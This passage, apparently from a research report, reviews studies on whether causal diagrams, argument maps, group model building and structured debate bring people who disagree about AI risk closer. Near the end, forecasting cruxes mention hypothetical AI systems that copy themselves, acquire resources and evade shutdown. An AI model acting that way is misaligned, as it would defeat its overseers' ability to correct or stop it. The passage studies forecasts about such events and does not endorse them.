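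Training may explain part of this, but it is unlikely to explain everything. The BARD users had 3.5 hours of training in how to choose variables, set out causes and query a network, while the others had 1.5 hours of general advice on reasoning with probabilities. In the team experiment, Korb and colleagues offered webinars to the people working alone. These covered pen-and-paper methods that could in principle solve every problem exactly. Most of the people working alone attended, and they still scored far below the teams.

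The software may have helped mainly by doing the arithmetic. Neither experiment had a group with a calculator for conditional probabilities but no diagram, so we can't tell how much people gained from seeing the arrows.

Korb and colleagues summarise another experiment by the BARD team, which dealt only with the arrows. Participants connected boxes chosen from a set the researchers provided. They then rated diagrams that they believed came from teammates and revised their own. The revised diagrams were substantially better, with effect sizes between 0.5 and 1.3. This is encouraging for diagram sharing, but the researchers had selected the supposed teammates' diagrams in advance, and real teammates might have been less helpful.

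People also have to be willing to do the work. About half of the participants in the team experiment dropped out. Of those assigned to BARD, 29% left during the training, compared with 12% of those assigned to work alone. IARPA had earlier tried to test all four teams' systems on volunteers who received little or no pay, but so many dropped out that it ended the trial early.

These results are hard to apply to AI risk, mainly because the problems had correct answers and supplied the probabilities needed to find them. People who reason correctly from the same numbers reach the same conclusion, so on such problems better reasoning automatically brings agreement. Korb and colleagues compare a Bayesian network to a calculator, which gives the right result for whatever numbers the user enters. If Eva and Dan used BARD, it would calculate both their results correctly, and they would still disagree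 about concealment. BARD has tools for collecting and combining uncertain estimates from several people, but Korb and colleagues left testing them to future research. They also scored only the reports, so their results don't show whether team members agreed with the report their team submitted.

### Argument maps in the classroom

Argument maps have no probability tables, so any benefit must come from laying out the reasons. In *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018) studied a twelve-week Princeton seminar in which first-year students turned passages of academic philosophy into argument maps. The students worked in groups of two or three, did another five and a half hours of exercises a week, and received detailed comments on their maps. At the start and end of the semester they answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the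 admission test for US law schools. The 105 seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly the second time, while 56 comparison students improved by about 0.5 (effect size 0.71).

Cullen and colleagues could not assign students to the seminar at random, so they recruited comparison students mainly from people who had wanted a place and not got one. The seminar students started 1.5 questions behind the comparison students, which gave them more room to improve. After adjusting for this, they estimated the seminar's advantage at 1.5 questions. They also had a grader mark essays by 15 seminar students and 44 students from a lecture course, without knowing who had written them. The seminar students' essays were better structured and showed a better understanding of the arguments.

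These results are good evidence that the seminar helped, but weaker evidence that the maps did. No comparison group received weeks of close reading and individual feedback without maps, and Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the maps from that of the teaching. Earlier courses in argument mapping had produced only slight gains on LSAT questions, so the quality of the Princeton teaching may have mattered a great deal.

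Each student also spent roughly 100 hours on the seminar's classes and exercises. An official who receives a finished map of the AI debate gets none of that practice.

### Diagrams for everyday decisions

*How causal information affects decisions* (Zheng, Marsh and colleagues, 2020) studied people who received a finished diagram and had to use it straight away. In the first experiment, 1,718 people advised a new college student who wanted to avoid gaining weight. The researchers counted "maintain a healthy diet" as the correct answer. Of the people given no further information, 88.8% chose it, compared with 80.1% of those who saw a small causal diagram of what affects weight.

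The drawing was probably not the problem, because presenting the same information as text had a similar effect (82.7%). The most common wrong answer was a half-hour walk every weekend, which 14.5% chose with the diagram and 9.1% without it. The diagram included exercise as a cause of healthy weight, and readers had to notice that one short walk a week was less than the diagram recommended.

A second experiment, about type 2 diabetes, had the opposite result. Participants advised a man newly diagnosed with the disease. Among those who did not have diabetes, 87% gave the best advice with a diagram and about 70% without one. Among those who did, 5 of 10 gave the best advice with a diagram and 8 of 13 without one, too few people to support a conclusion.

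Zheng and colleagues then repeated both questions with new participants and found the same pattern. They also asked people how confident they were. On the weight question, 70% of people with a diagram felt very confident, compared with 83% of those without one. On the diabetes question, among people without the disease, the shares were 69% with a diagram and 42% without.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that people have trouble combining a diagram with what they already believe. In a fourth experiment, people with a diagram correctly answered 81% of questions about invented machines, robots and aliens, so most could read one. On a question about reducing the risk in a retirement portfolio, 70% were right without causal information and 58% with it.

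The evidence that familiar topics cause the trouble is stronger than the evidence that a person's own expertise does. On the retirement question, people who thought they knew less about finance than others their age did much worse with a diagram than without one (52% against 81%), while people who thought they knew more did only slightly worse (62% against 67%). If confidence in one's own knowledge were the cause, the diagram should have hurt the second group more. These groups were small, though, and the difference may be due to chance.

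Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025), in *Causal information changes how we reason*, asked 337 people to explain their choices on similar questions. Again, people did worse with a diagram (50.1% correct) than without causal information (61.6%). They based their explanations on side effects, personal experience and how easy each option was to carry out. One person rejected a healthy diet as too hard to keep up, while another chose it because it was easy. Among people who saw a diagram, those who said they had relied only on the information provided were more likely to be right.

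Some of the "wrong" answers may have been reasonable. Someone who expects a student to abandon a diet but keep up a weekly walk has a good reason to recommend the walk, and the diagram did not include willpower. Officials choosing between AI policies will also consider whether a measure is feasible, so a causal diagram that omits this may be of limited use to them.

### Smaller diagrams

Diagrams can help on familiar topics if they show little more than the decision requires. Kleinberg and Marsh (2023), in *Less is more*, prepared diagrams of 12 boxes on topics such as buying a house and saving for retirement, then cut each one down to the part relevant to a particular question. In an experiment with 400 people, average accuracy was 54% with no diagram, 59% with the full diagram and 75% with the small one. Adding two boxes to the small diagram lowered accuracy to 63%, which was not significantly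 better than having no diagram. In another experiment, highlighting the relevant route within the full diagram raised accuracy from 65% to 81%.

Meyer's 23-box network of Carlsmith's report is about twice the size of the full diagrams in these experiments, which gave people no significant help.

Cutting down a diagram requires knowing which part matters. Kleinberg and Marsh kept only the causal routes that led to the answer they had designated as best, so their small diagrams also served as hints. Cutting down a diagram of AI risk this way would require first deciding which policy is right.

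In one of Kleinberg and Marsh's questions, a small diagram changed many people's advice to a man who wanted to lose weight. Without a diagram, 96% advised him to add vegetables to his recipes and 1% advised him to skip the television adverts. With the diagram, in which food advertising affected diet and diet affected weight, 55% chose the vegetables and 44% chose skipping the adverts. Kleinberg and Marsh did not consider either choice the correct one. The full diagram had a much weaker effect, so the result depended on which boxes were included.

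### What experts and officials bring to a diagram

People who work on AI policy already have views about AI, so the experiments on familiar topics are probably the better guide to how they would react to a diagram. Those experiments are still an imperfect guide, because the participants were members of the public making quick choices about things like diet and savings, and the researchers measured whether they picked a designated answer. A diagram that distracts someone from a good decision might still help them see where a colleague disagrees, but these experiments did not test that.

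Specialists may also override a diagram. *Knowledge-driven enhancements for task composition in bioinformatics* describes a test of software that presented arguments about biological data to 18 people. More than half of the biologists set aside its results and used their own knowledge of the data. They may have been right to, because the researchers had arbitrarily changed which information the software treated as trustworthy. *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, a review of experiments on visual aids for probability problems, reports that some non-specialists also ignored the visuals because they found them confusing or untrustworthy.

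Simplifying a diagram could increase distrust among people who know the subject. When Kleinberg and Marsh let 800 people choose how much information to see, participants with postgraduate education did worse with the small diagrams than other participants did. The researchers suggest that these participants may have suspected that something important was missing. In the researchers' earlier work, people trusted a causal model less when it left out something they expected to find. Eva would probably trust a diagram of safety testing less if it had no box for concealment.

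Letting readers decide whether they need a diagram is also unreliable. In the same experiment, people who declined a diagram were the most confident on average but only 65% accurate, while those who chose the small one were 80% accurate. Participants chose their own groups, so the diagram may not explain the whole difference.

A facilitator could try to avoid both problems by first asking officials to sketch their own view, then showing them where it differs from the shared diagram. For each decision, the facilitator could highlight the relevant part of the diagram and leave the rest visible. Because highlighting can steer people, supporters of each policy should choose which route to highlight. In a discussion of compulsory incident reports, for example, Ana would highlight the route through failed safeguards, and her critic would highlight the direct arrow from deployment to harm. This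 procedure fits the experimental results, but researchers would need to test it on people who know the subject.

### Does explaining a policy make people more moderate?

Drawing a causal diagram of a policy requires people to say how it would produce its effects. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, proposed that people hold extreme political views partly because they overestimate how well they understand complex policies, and that explaining how a policy works can moderate those views. Participants who were asked to explain a policy in detail became less sure of their understanding and more moderate in their attitudes. Asking people to list reasons for their preferences did not have these effects. In a further experiment, explaining how a policy works also reduced donations to political advocacy groups.

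Other researchers have failed to reproduce this result, so it is a weak reason to prefer causal diagrams to argument maps for political disputes. FORRT's atlas of replications lists two later papers that tested *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* and records both as failures. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) ran three close replications, and none of the key effects was statistically significant. Walker and colleagues (2023) also found that the method did not reduce extremism.

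The replications deserve more weight than the original. Crawford and Ruscio preregistered theirs, committing to a plan before collecting data, which left them less freedom to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. A second team then reached the same conclusion. Non-significant results don't rule out a small effect, and explaining a policy might moderate opinions when people judge it by its consequences but not when they feel a principle is at stake. But a facilitator who asks Eva and Dan to explain how safety tests prevent disasters should not expect this alone to bring their positions closer.

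The exercise could still be useful to them. Eva might support compulsory safety tests, try to draw how they would prevent a catastrophe, and find that she can't say who would stop a company from releasing a system that failed them. She could treat this as a detail to settle later and support the tests as strongly as before, but Dan could see the gap in her diagram and ask her who would stop the company.

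## Do groups that build a model together come to agree?

In group model building, a facilitator helps stakeholders draw a causal model of a problem together. Companies, government departments and local communities have used the method for decades, often on problems the participants have to deal with afterwards. Participants' views usually become more alike, but it is hard to tell whether the diagram causes this, and participants are poor judges of how much their views have changed.

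### How a session works

Group model building comes from system dynamics, which uses feedback loops to explain how a system behaves over time. *Group Model Building in a Pressure Cooker* (Gerrits and Vaandrager, 2017) describes the usual stages. Before the group meets, the modeller interviews the participants or reads relevant documents, then drafts a preliminary model. The interviews also help the modeller learn about conflicts within the group. In the first sessions, participants agree on the problem and its boundaries, so that they don't try to model everything. They then name causes and effects, starting with the obvious ones and working back to earlier causes. A varied group helps at this stage because people with similar outlooks tend to produce a less complete model.

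Gerrits and Vaandrager ran a project in 2013 for officials in Rotterdam, who wanted to know how far the city could cut spending on waste and cleaning before it set off a downward spiral. In an invented example of how such a group might draw its arrows, one official proposes "litter on the streets" as a variable, and another says that litter makes residents complain. The facilitator asks whether complaints rise when litter rises, whether anyone disagrees, and whether the effect is big enough to matter. If the group accepts the claim, the facilitator draws an arrow from litter to complaints and marks it with a plus. A third official says that complaints make the city send out more cleaners, and everyone agrees that cleaners reduce litter. The arrows now form a balancing loop, and the group can see that a budget cut would weaken it.

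Facilitators bring out conflicting views, keep the discussion on the subject and stop anyone from dominating it (McCardle-Keurentjes, Rouwette and colleagues, *Is Group Model Building worthwhile?*). They don't argue for a position of their own. To collect variables, they may use the nominal group technique, in which people write down their ideas separately before sharing them.

These groups usually produce a causal loop diagram, which contains no probabilities, though some go on to build a computer simulation. Participants can agree on every arrow in the diagram and still disagree about the probabilities, as Eva and Dan did about concealment.

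### What researchers have counted

A 2002 review by Rouwette, Vennix and van Mullekom drew on more than a hundred published studies. Few were experiments, and researchers collecting quantitative data most often used a questionnaire at the end of the workshop. In *Recent evidence on the effectiveness of group model building* (2016), Scott, Cavana and Cameron found at least 45 quantitative studies published since 1987. Only some of these compared people who built a model with people who didn't, because they include before-and-after comparisons and observational studies as well as controlled experiments. Scott and colleagues concluded that some evidence shows group model building supports communication and consensus better than traditional facilitation, and they recommended that researchers supplement their surveys with more objective measures.

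*Group Model Building Wins* (Dwyer and Stave, 2008) compares two teams that worked on urban growth in Las Vegas over the same two years, one by building a model and the other through traditional facilitation. It calls the result clear evidence of the value of group model building. But with only one team on each side, differences between the teams' members could also explain the result.

Few studies have measured agreement so far. In *How Do We Learn from System Dynamics Models?*, O'Neill, Keith and colleagues (2026) reviewed 32 studies published between 2010 and 2024, 23 of them experiments. Only five of the 32 measured consensus or learning by the group as a whole, while most looked at what individuals came to understand. O'Neill and colleagues also warn that people whose views converge may have conformed or compromised rather than reached a shared understanding.

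### Workshops whose effects lasted a year

The best evidence that the effects last comes from the New Zealand public service. Scott's *Mechanisms for Understanding Mental Model Change in Group Model Building* describes four groups of 11 to 15 middle managers and subject experts, 52 people in all, who had to decide how to carry out a new strategy. Each group met twice, for three hours and then for two. They defined the problem, chose the main variables, sketched how these had changed over time, drew causal loop diagrams and looked for the best places to intervene.

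Before and after the workshops, participants recorded which actions they would recommend. Only 15% of the later responses were the same as before, while 47% came from other participants and 38% were new ideas that came out of the modelling. Participants' recommendations became more alike. The changes were still there a year later, even though the organisation had changed in the meantime and so nobody had carried out the recommendations or reminded participants of them.

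The study had no comparison group, though, so five hours of discussion without a diagram might have had the same effect. It also measured which actions people recommended, not what they believed about causes. Scott treats a lasting change in recommendations as a sign that people's mental models had changed, but by that measure Ana and her critic would count as perfectly aligned even though they want incident reports for different reasons.

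Valcourt, Walters and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the efficacy of a group model building workshop*, looked directly at how people understood causes. They interviewed participants before several community workshops, turned the interviews into causal loop diagrams and compared these with the model that each group drew. They found more agreement in the workshops than in the interviews about which factors mattered, how these were connected and which feedback loops they formed. This kind of agreement is closer to what the proposal for AI risk needs. But a group's diagram doesn't show what each member privately believes, because someone who doubted an arrow and kept quiet would appear to have accepted it.

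### When participants think they agree

*Cognitive change and consensus forming in facilitated modelling* (de Gooyert, Rouwette and colleagues, 2022) studied eight workshops to find out how far participants' own reports can stand in for measurements. The researchers assessed participants' views before and after the workshops, and also asked them what they had experienced. Participants changed their minds, and their views became more alike. But the amount of change they reported was unrelated to the amount the researchers observed. Reported and observed consensus were modestly correlated.

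A workshop can change minds on average even if participants can't tell whose minds it changed. The table shows an invented group of five people who each gave a probability before and after the workshop, then rated how much their thinking had changed.

| Participant | Measured change (percentage points) | Reported change (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Farah | 0 | 4 |
| Greg | 5 | 5 |
| Hana | 10 | 3 |
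| Ivan | 15 | 5 |
| Joan | 20 | 4 |

The average measured change is 10 points and the average rating is 4.2 out of 5, but the correlation between the two columns is zero. Joan changed her estimate by 20 points and Farah didn't change hers at all, but they gave the same rating. An evaluator who saw only one of the columns would conclude that the workshop had changed people's thinking.

People may misjudge their own learning. Scott mentions hindsight bias, which leads people to assume that they have always held their current view, so they would report too little change. Someone who enjoyed the day might report too much. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier research in which participants often didn't recognise that their mental models had changed.

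Random error in either measure weakens the observed correlation, so failing to find one doesn't prove that participants have no insight into their own thinking. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5, but only 60% of the variation in the reports and 50% of the variation in the measured changes reflects real differences between people. The observed correlation would then be expected to be 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.5), or about 0.27, which a small study could easily miss. Even so, an evaluator couldn't substitute one measure for the other.

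Participants may be somewhat better at judging agreement because they can hear what the others say. Their reports could still be quite inaccurate if they correlate only modestly with measured agreement. With a correlation of 0.3, for example, the reports would account for only 9% of the variation in measured agreement.

de Gooyert, in *Improving facilitated modelling*, explains how a group can form the wrong impression. A chair may announce that everyone agrees and move on to the next topic without giving anyone a chance to object. The people in the room have then reached a consensus as far as they can see, but only someone who collects each person's beliefs separately can check whether they match. Perceived consensus and measured agreement can combine in four ways:

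| | Beliefs are similar | Beliefs differ |
|---|---|---|
| **People think they agree** | Accurate perception of agreement | False consensus |
| **People think they disagree** | Pluralistic ignorance | Accurate perception of disagreement |

Ana and Ben would be in a false consensus if they endorsed the same sentence about safeguards but never discovered that they meant different probabilities by it. Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most people agree but think they don't. Suppose four of five funders privately believe that a research programme has failed, but each assumes that the others still support it. They may keep funding it even though most want to stop.

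A satisfaction survey can't detect either mistake. People in a false consensus will report that their group reached agreement, just as people who really agree would. The survey after the New Zealand workshops was also weak because participants compared the workshop with a hypothetical "normal" meeting that nobody had held. They preferred the workshop. De Gooyert compares such judgements to those of people in brainstorming groups, who are convinced they produce more together than they would working separately and pooling their ideas.

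Workshops can also be pleasant because participants avoid sensitive subjects. De Gooyert suspects that this is more likely when an organisation wants to build team spirit as well as analyse a problem. In *Client perceptions of reported outcomes of group model building*, Scott, Cavana and Cameron interviewed 12 New Zealand public servants who commission or run group decision processes. The interviewees generally valued trust and agreement more than the quality of the resulting policy. A facilitator who depends on such clients has little reason to look for hidden disagreements.

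A researcher could detect false consensus and pluralistic ignorance by asking each participant privately for a probability and a guess at the others' average. A group has false consensus if the probabilities differ widely but everyone guesses an average close to their own, and pluralistic ignorance if the probabilities are similar but everyone guesses an average far from their own. These questions take a few minutes and don't require participants to judge how much they have learned.

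### The diagram, the facilitator or the conversation?

McCardle-Keurentjes and colleagues tested whether model building works better than an ordinary meeting. They randomly assigned business students to 13 groups that built a causal loop diagram with a facilitator and 13 that held a meeting chaired by one of their own members. The students played the managers of the *Saturday Evening Post*, an American magazine with falling profits. Each of the five managers in a group had information about a different department, and the group had an hour to decide what to do. The researchers then put each group's decision into a simulation of the magazine to see how it would affect the finances.

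Students in the model-building groups and the other groups didn't differ significantly in how they rated the discussion's reasoning, openness to new ideas, participation and use of evidence, or in how satisfied they were. The average reasoning rating was 3.75 with a model and 3.80 without one, a tiny difference compared with the variation among students. The financial results didn't differ significantly either. With 65 students on each side, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on the ratings, but probably not a large one. The researchers also measured consensus, but they hadn't analysed those data when they wrote the paper, which they describe as work in progress.

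An hour may have been too short, compared with the five hours the New Zealand groups had. Students new to the method had to learn it and draw a diagram, which may have left them little time to discuss what to do, while the other groups could start comparing options at once.

Students with a more experienced facilitator rated reasoning and participation higher and were more satisfied. But there were only five facilitators, three with little experience and two with a moderate amount, so the difference could come from their personalities rather than their experience.

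A later experiment, *Potential benefits of model use in group model building* (McCardle‐Keurentjes, Rouwette and colleagues, 2018), used the same magazine problem to test the diagram without any conversation. According to a conference abstract, *Potential benefits of using a causal loop diagram in group model building*, 93 students worked alone but imagined that they belonged to a group. Some drew a causal loop diagram, some received a finished one, some received a diagram along with everyone's information, and a control group received only notes from a meeting. Using a diagram had no effect on how much importance students gave to the critical information, how well they understood the problem or how confident they were.

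This experiment couldn't test agreement, because the students worked alone. But it makes it less likely that the diagram alone produces the benefits of a workshop. Among the students who drew one, those who gave more weight to the critical information also tended to understand the problem better and feel more confident. Drawing may help people who engage with it properly, or the more able students may have done well on all three measures.

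A group can also draw a diagram together without discussing what its members disagree about. In a published reply to de Gooyert, Alberto Franco, who studies how groups use models, reports that a large proportion of groups working without a facilitator never bring out their conflicting views. He doubts that modelling alone brings these views out, and considers the facilitator's role critical. He adds that moderate disagreement about ideas can improve a group's work, as long as personal conflict stays low.

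Participants tend to give the diagram more credit. Scott analysed interviews with 30 people a year after the New Zealand workshops and compared their comments with four explanations of why group model building changes minds. The comments best matched the explanation that the diagram acts as a boundary object. In Scott's count, 36 comments supported it and one opposed it, while no other explanation had more than eight in its favour. People said that everyone could contribute and see their ideas on the board, and that discussing a neutral diagram kept them from attacking one another.

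The count exaggerates the difference. Scott divided the boundary-object explanation into seven parts and the others into three or four, which gave it more chances to match a comment. Some comments also count more than once, such as one person's remark that there was less "ego", which supports two parts of the boundary-object explanation and another explanation. One of the 36 comments, "I think just having the conversation made a difference", is evidence for the conversation rather than the diagram. Scott acknowledges that the choice of parts was somewhat arbitrary and that people don't fully understand their own learning. He therefore claims only that the boundary-object explanation best fits what participants remember.

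Many interview participants valued being able to change the diagram, which suggests that this feature might matter. *Explaining how group model building supports enduring agreement* (Scott, 2017) lists it as one of five conditions for success. The others are that the group has a structured task, produces something tangible, represents the complexity of the system and shows causal links. A group could meet all five conditions with a whiteboard and no software.

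Different modelling methods may also have different strengths. *Evaluating Facilitated Modelling Processes and Outcomes* (Herrera, McCardle-Keurentjes and Videira, 2016) compared two methods with the management teams of two organisations. Each team split in half and worked on a real problem. One half used group model building throughout, while the other first mapped its members' own views of the problem and possible actions, then moved on to a simulation. The halves that began with maps expressed a wider range of views and changed their minds more, while those that used group model building talked more about causes and were more committed to the final decision. These results are tentative because there were only four small groups and none worked without a model, but they are a reason not to treat commitment as evidence that people have changed their minds.

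The Rotterdam project tested two ways to save time. The 17 officials built the preliminary model themselves, with guidance, and all came from the city's strategy department. To make up for the lack of variety, Gerrits and Vaandrager had them collect data from a wide range of sources. The two researchers concluded that the shortcuts made most outcomes worse, and recommended against them. They ran and evaluated the project themselves. They had no parallel group that followed the full procedure, so they can't say how much harm each shortcut did. The department had also been deeply divided about whether to do the project.

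### Would the results carry over to AI risk?

The participants in most of these studies belonged to one organisation or played people who did. They could meet in one room, and their superiors could make them carry out a joint decision. AI companies, governments, funders and researchers have no common superior, and most of the people whose cooperation matters would never attend a model-building workshop.

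The New Zealand results suggest that this is a serious problem. When participants judged the conclusions of workshops they hadn't attended, they did not generally prefer them to the alternatives. People therefore seem to have liked their own workshop's conclusions because they had helped to reach them. If fifteen representatives agreed on a diagram of AI risk, each would still have to persuade colleagues who had not taken part.

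Publishing the diagram wouldn't solve this. Star and Griesemer's boundary objects worked at a distance because separate groups could interpret them differently. In a workshop, people instead use the diagram to revise their ideas together, and Scott warns that these uses differ. Someone who downloads a finished network of Carlsmith's report can't change it with others and has no facilitator to ask what they doubt. If anyone could edit the diagram online, users could change it together but would still have no facilitator, and Franco's observation suggests that they might never discuss their real disagreements.

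Rivalry gives people reasons to hide what they believe. An AI company may not want competitors or regulators to know how likely it thinks its safeguards are to fail. Rivals can still cooperate, as governments have by using shared models in treaty negotiations, but agreement among them is weaker evidence of what they believe. De Gooyert suggests interviewing participants beforehand about sensitive issues. For AI risk, an interviewer could promise confidentiality and then present the concerns to the whole group without saying who raised them.

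People who work on AI risk also get little feedback. Rotterdam's officials could cut street cleaning and see whether the streets got dirtier. Scott notes that even in ordinary organisations, people have trouble learning from results because they can't easily tell which decision caused them. For the catastrophes that worry Eva, there may be no results to learn from until it is too late. One New Zealand participant complained that the process didn't help to separate "good ideas and dumb ones", and another that the group had no way to check whether it had got the answer right. Their groups' agreement lasted a year, but nobody tested it in that time by carrying out the recommendations. Agreement on a diagram of AI risk could last just as long without being tested.

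A better test would compare groups that draw a diagram with groups that only talk, give both the same facilitators, and follow up with everyone a year later. Recruiting enough people would be difficult. Members of a group influence one another, so each group provides only one independent measurement of agreement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, researchers would need about 64 groups of each kind, or 640 people in groups of five. Few AI experts are likely to volunteer, since only about a tenth of those Field emailed even answered a survey. Most of the groups would probably have to discuss another contested subject, with a few groups of AI specialists to check whether the results are similar.

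## What happened when people who disagree about AI risk compared their reasoning in numbers?

In 2023, 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk spent eight weeks comparing their forecasts and the reasons for them. By the end, each side could explain most of the other's case, but their probabilities of catastrophe still differed by more than a factor of 100. They also looked for questions whose answers would bring them closer by 2030, but one of the best would close only about 5% of the gap.

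### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute had already asked AI experts and superforecasters to try to persuade one another. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median expert gave a 3% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group changed the other's forecasts much. Some readers of the results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments for AI risk, or that none of the experts could make the case well.

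To find out, the organisers ran a smaller, more intensive follow-up in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Eleven participants, nine of them superforecasters, were sceptics who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1%. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers whom the organisers expected to put the probability of catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of the concerned group.

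Everyone forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below 1 million or yearly world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. This definition is much narrower than Carlsmith's because it excludes a future in which AI permanently disempowers humanity but leaves billions of people alive.

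The sceptics read background material on AI risk and questioned specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Both groups debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median member of the concerned group spent 31.

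| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4–55% |

The most worried sceptic's final estimate was therefore lower than that of the least worried member of the concerned group. The narrow definition explains only some of this gap. When the organisers asked whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the median was 1% among sceptics and 32% in the concerned group.

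Six members of the concerned group lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. But three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public were reacting to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and officials were starting to discuss regulation. Another moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that people would survive, which changed how they divided the outcomes more than how much they worried. The organisers had no comparison group that followed the news for eight weeks without debating, so they can't say how much of the fall from 25% to 20% came from the debate.

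Participants exchanged arguments and numbers but didn't build a diagram together, so we can't conclude from the project that a shared diagram would have failed. It might not have helped much, though, since Carlsmith's reviewers started from a shared structure and their estimates still varied widely.

### Could each side explain the other's case?

At the end of the project, the organisers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. Both groups described the sceptical case similarly: extinction would require many things to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, and the arguments for AI risk are mostly theoretical. They also largely agreed on what the best arguments for concern were, including fast progress, the technical difficulty of alignment and the pressure on companies to be careless. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that misunderstanding was probably not the main source of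 the disagreement.

The match was imperfect. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the concerned group's own list began with the claim that survival requires many things to go right, which was missing from the sceptics' version. The sceptics put more weight than the concerned group did on the precautionary argument that an extremely bad outcome deserves caution even if it is unlikely. Some participants also complained that the other group had misunderstood them.

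The organisers judged the match by comparing the lists. They could have set a stricter test by asking each participant to predict the other group's probabilities, as Ana could fill in Ben's tables. A sceptic may know that the concerned group considers alignment difficult and still not know whether that group puts the chance of failure at 30% or 90%. Still, when people can list most of their opponents' reasons after weeks of discussion, a failure to explain the arguments is unlikely to be the only reason their estimates differ by more than a hundredfold.

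### How to put a number on a crux

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions that would each take about ten minutes to forecast and four that would each take about an hour. All but one of the questions concerned events by 2030.

For each possible event C, participants estimated how likely it was and what probability they would give to catastrophe, U, if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues worked out the probability of catastrophe without C from these answers. They then calculated the value of information as the amount by which someone could expect their forecast to improve, on a logarithmic scoring rule, from learning whether C happened:

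VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

Here D measures how far a new probability q has moved from an old probability p:

D(q, p) = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

Statisticians call D the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the forecast hasn't changed and grows as the two probabilities move apart. The logarithms are base 10.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she will raise her probability of catastrophe to 28%. Since her two possible future forecasts must average 20%, she will otherwise lower it to (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65, or 15.7%. The calculation has three steps:

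- If the AI does this, D = 0.28 × log(0.28 / 0.20) + 0.72 × log(0.72 / 0.80) ≈ 0.00797.
- If it doesn't, D = 0.157 × log(0.157 / 0.20) + 0.843 × log(0.843 / 0.80) ≈ 0.00267.
- The value of information is 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 ≈ 0.0045.

Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth about 0.217 to Alice (−0.20 × log 0.20 − 0.80 × log 0.80). The shutdown question's value of 0.0045 is about 2% of that, which is about as good as the questions that the concerned group found most informative.

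This measure is the same as the mutual information that Hickman, who worked on the project, uses to score questions, but in different units. It treats a move from 0.1% to 0.2% as a bigger change than a count of percentage points would, which Rosenberg and colleagues wanted because most sceptics gave very low probabilities. Even so, someone who is almost certain has little left to learn. Knowing the outcome for certain is worth about 0.24 to someone who gives a probability of 25%, but only 0.0034 to someone who gives 0.1%, so the fairest comparison between the groups uses percentages of each person's maximum.

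### What would change their minds by 2030?

The table shows how informative seven of the questions were to the median member of each group, as a percentage of perfect information.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster puts existential risk from AI at 5% or more | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 0.90% | 1.35% |
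| Top superforecasters think technology that could cause extinction is at least 90% likely by 2100 | 0.45% | 0% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 0% | 2.43% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 0.00% | 2.04% |
| The US government requires tests of AI systems before deployment | 0% | 0% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 0% | 0% |

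Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If alignment researchers halved their estimates, a concerned participant might infer that the researchers had seen good evidence, so this isn't necessarily deference. But of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers, seven wouldn't change their forecasts at all. One sceptic said that the researchers seemed to think very differently, so any change would depend on why they had changed their minds.

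A shared diagram would need to represent this. If it had a box for the opinions of alignment researchers, the concerned group would want an arrow from that box to catastrophe, because they see those opinions as evidence about the risk. Most sceptics would leave the arrow out. The organisers could have spent weeks refining the probabilities for that box without learning anything that mattered to the sceptics.

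Several often-debated subjects, including economic growth and compulsory testing, had no value for the median person in either group. Participants gave sensible reasons for ignoring growth. Some thought 4% growth was not very unusual by historical standards, and others didn't see how it related to catastrophe. But poor wording may also explain some of the zeros. Both groups considered instrumental convergence important to the dispute, yet a question about whether researchers would publish four peer-reviewed examples of it scored zero. Some participants expected weak examples to count.

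An impressive scientific result from an AI wouldn't necessarily bring the two groups closer to agreement either. One question was whether an AI would solve the Collatz conjecture or another famous open maths problem. If it did, the median forecasts of catastrophe would be 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the concerned group. If it didn't, they would be 0.10% and about 24%.

### Why a good crux closes so little of the gap

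The best crux for the largest number of pairs was whether evaluators would find that AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation. Some version of this question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The question named METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities and was then called ARC Evals.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with two participants whom they call Blake and Yael.

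| | Blake, a sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find the capabilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
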